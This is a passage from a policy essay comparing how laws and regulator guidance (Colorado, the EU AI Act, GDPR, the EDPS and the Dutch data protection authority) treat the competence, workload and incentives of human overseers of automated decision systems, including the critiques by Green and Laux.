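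Businesses and campaigners wanted opposite changes to the rules. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) noted that the August proposals contained two alternative standards for rebutting the presumption, one easier for companies to meet. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to prepare, and objected that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and two other groups called for stronger rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted version expressly covers loan servicing and debt collection.

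It is uncertain when any of this will take practical effect. In early December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, Staney reports, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and deployers have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Two sets of guidance on working conditions

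Two European regulators have published more detailed guidance on overseers' working conditions than these laws contain, but it is not binding. The EDPS published its checklist in May 2026 for EU institutions to assess themselves, and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens issued its document in 2025 as a consultation draft, and warns that not every question in it suits every process.

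The European checklist recommends a "competency matrix", which lists the skills each role requires and guides the assessment of candidates. The benefits office's matrix might require every overseer to know the income rules and which documents the software reads, and one of the five to be able to analyse error rates. Top managers should also be trained in oversight, which could matter as much as training overseers because managers set the targets.

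The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, whereas a sign-off quota sets a minimum. At ten minutes a file, the maximum for a seven-hour shift would be 42 files, and five overseers could review 1,050 in a five-day week, just enough for the office's 1,000. The checklist also advises against giving overseers other tasks at the same time, and recommends rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

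Operators should be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. An overseer who noticed the back-payment error could then stop all the affected refusals instead of correcting them one by one. After a failure, the organisation should look for the underlying cause and avoid scapegoating.

The advice on performance measures is less careful. The checklist lists error detection rate and override frequency as example indicators, but does not mention false overrides. If the benefits office's overseers demanded much less evidence before reversing a refusal, as in the signal detection example, their detection rate would rise from 50% to 84% and their override rate from 4.4% to 18.7%. A manager might take both increases as signs of vigilance, but 145 of the 187 overrides would be mistaken, and the office would issue three times as many wrong decisions as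 the system makes alone.

Another item on the checklist could expose the problem by having someone audit a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, with different types of outcome. The sample would include about 19 of the 187 overrides, and an auditor who re-examined them would find 14 or 15 mistaken. The checklist also suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, which can reveal a badly designed screen but could easily turn into a speed score like the one at Cigna.

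The Dutch draft is more direct about targets. In it, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a culture of efficiency can harm human intervention, for example when overseers must assess a set number of decisions a day and "may not have or take enough time". The regulator sets no standard time per file, because a decision with minor consequences may need less time. It also asks employers not to train overseers to favour the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers.

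The draft's position on punishment is harder to apply. It says that overseers should be able to go against the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for them. An employer could reconcile these statements by disciplining overseers who sign files unread and giving feedback to those who checked properly but judged wrongly. The employer would then have to examine how overseers reached their decisions.

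The authority cites the pilot of Poland's job-seeker profiling as an example of what to avoid. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Such training makes overseers less effective even if it explains the system well. The authority recognises that monitoring by the employer can also discourage overseers from making corrections, and it treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation.

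### Whether competence is regulated more closely than incentives

The table compares what each rule requires. The last two rows are guidance.

| Rule | Competence | Time and authority | Performance measures | Who must show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | Authority and "support"; no minimum time | None for overseers | Provider documents the design; deployer keeps logs |
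| GDPR Article 22 | Competence, under official guidelines | Authority, under official guidelines | None | Organisation making the decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Competence and training | Authority, enough staff and protection from punishment | Regular evaluation of decisions, but not of individual overseers | Platform |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | None; the ICO treats routine agreement as a warning | Organisation making the decision |
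| California privacy regulations | Ability to interpret and use the output | Authority; no minimum time | None | Business relying on human involvement |
| Colorado law and rules | Training; expertise counts as evidence | Authority; sufficient time counts as evidence | Departing from the output counts as evidence | Deployer rebutting the presumption |
| European checklist | Competency matrix and tests | Maximum workload and power to halt the system | Error detection rate and override frequency | Institution assesses itself |
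| Dutch draft | Knowledge of the subject and the algorithm | Enough time and freedom to disagree | Override rate and deliberately planted errors | Organisation using the algorithm |

The law regulates overseers' competence more closely than their incentives. Most of the binding rules require competence or treat it as evidence, but none limits the number of files an overseer must close or prohibits pay based on sign-offs. The legal scholar Johann Laux similarly found that the AI Act is concerned with overseers' competence but offers little guidance on making their oversight effective. He identifies harmful incentives as a separate reason why overseers fail.

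Regulators can inspect a training record more easily than they can judge a manager's expectations, which may explain part of the difference. Employers also have legitimate reasons to measure output, so a ban on all targets would go too far. But a regulator could ask to see the targets as well as the training records, which show what overseers are able to do but not what their employer rewards them for doing.

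An older American rule addresses incentives directly. Federal regulations forbid health insurers and employers' health plans from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing claims reviewers based on "the likelihood that the individual will support the denial of benefits". This clearly rules out a bonus for denials, but it's less clear that it rules out scoring reviewers on speed. A speed score favours denials only if denying is quicker than approving, and Cigna and its former doctors disagree about whether it is.

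### The dispute over relying on overseers at all

Some critics think better rules for overseers would not solve the main problem. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. In his view, the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, give governments a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto junior staff.

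Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. Adding a person would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or remove their human overseers.

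One reply is that unreliable oversight can still be worth having, since the benefits office's overseers save 25 people a week from a wrongful refusal. Better conditions can also improve performance. For example, students who had practised with missed alarms overlooked far fewer faults. Neither point provides the evidence Green demands, though both count against a claim that oversight never works. To meet that demand, the office would have to publish its error figures and let the public judge whether protecting those claimants justifies the cost of the reviews and the extra wrongful payments they cause.

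Approval in advance also has limits. No one reviewing the benefits software before it was introduced could have known that a local employer would later settle a pay dispute. Overseers can respond to such changes and to individual circumstances, such as a protected address. Institutions can also fail. A government department ran Robodebt for years, and a ministry defended Poland's profiling system. Green's proposal is therefore more convincing as a condition for relying on overseers than as a replacement for them.

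The EDPS accepts part of his criticism. It warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet", and that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until its faults are fixed. That standard would prevent an agency from using overseers to excuse a bad system. It helps less with a system whose errors are serious but too rare to require frequent intervention.

Laux has similar doubts about people but draws a different conclusion. His article on "institutionalised distrust" argues that democracies have long assumed that officials may be incompetent or biased, and have designed institutions to limit the damage. Elections end officials' mandates, courts review their decisions, and several people share important powers. Laux would apply the same thinking to overseers, using principles including justification, collective decisions, limited mandates, accountability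 and transparency.

He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects one already made. A judge who sets bail using a risk score does the first, and an officer who reviews an automated refusal does the second. The distinction affects which safeguards make sense. A judge could record a view before seeing the score, while the benefits office could ask a second officer to recheck a sample of upheld refusals.

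The main objections to Laux's approach are the staff time it requires and its effect on morale. Collective decisions on every file would more than double the benefits office's review hours. Overseers who feel distrusted may also avoid overrides that they would have to defend, unless their employer scrutinises approvals as closely. Institutional distrust doesn't remove the need for competence either, because overseers who share a gap in their knowledge will miss the same errors.

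*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. The idea suits banking because systems there can act too quickly for anyone to check each decision, and British banks already have named senior managers who answer to regulators for their part of the business.

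Holding senior managers accountable could also correct the imbalance between competence and incentives. A senior manager who has to answer for wrong refusals has a reason to question a quota that causes them and, unlike a junior overseer, the power to remove it. But managers can answer only for errors that someone finds. If the benefits office never re-examined its upheld refusals, its director could take full responsibility for the system without knowing that 25 people a week were wrongly losing their money.
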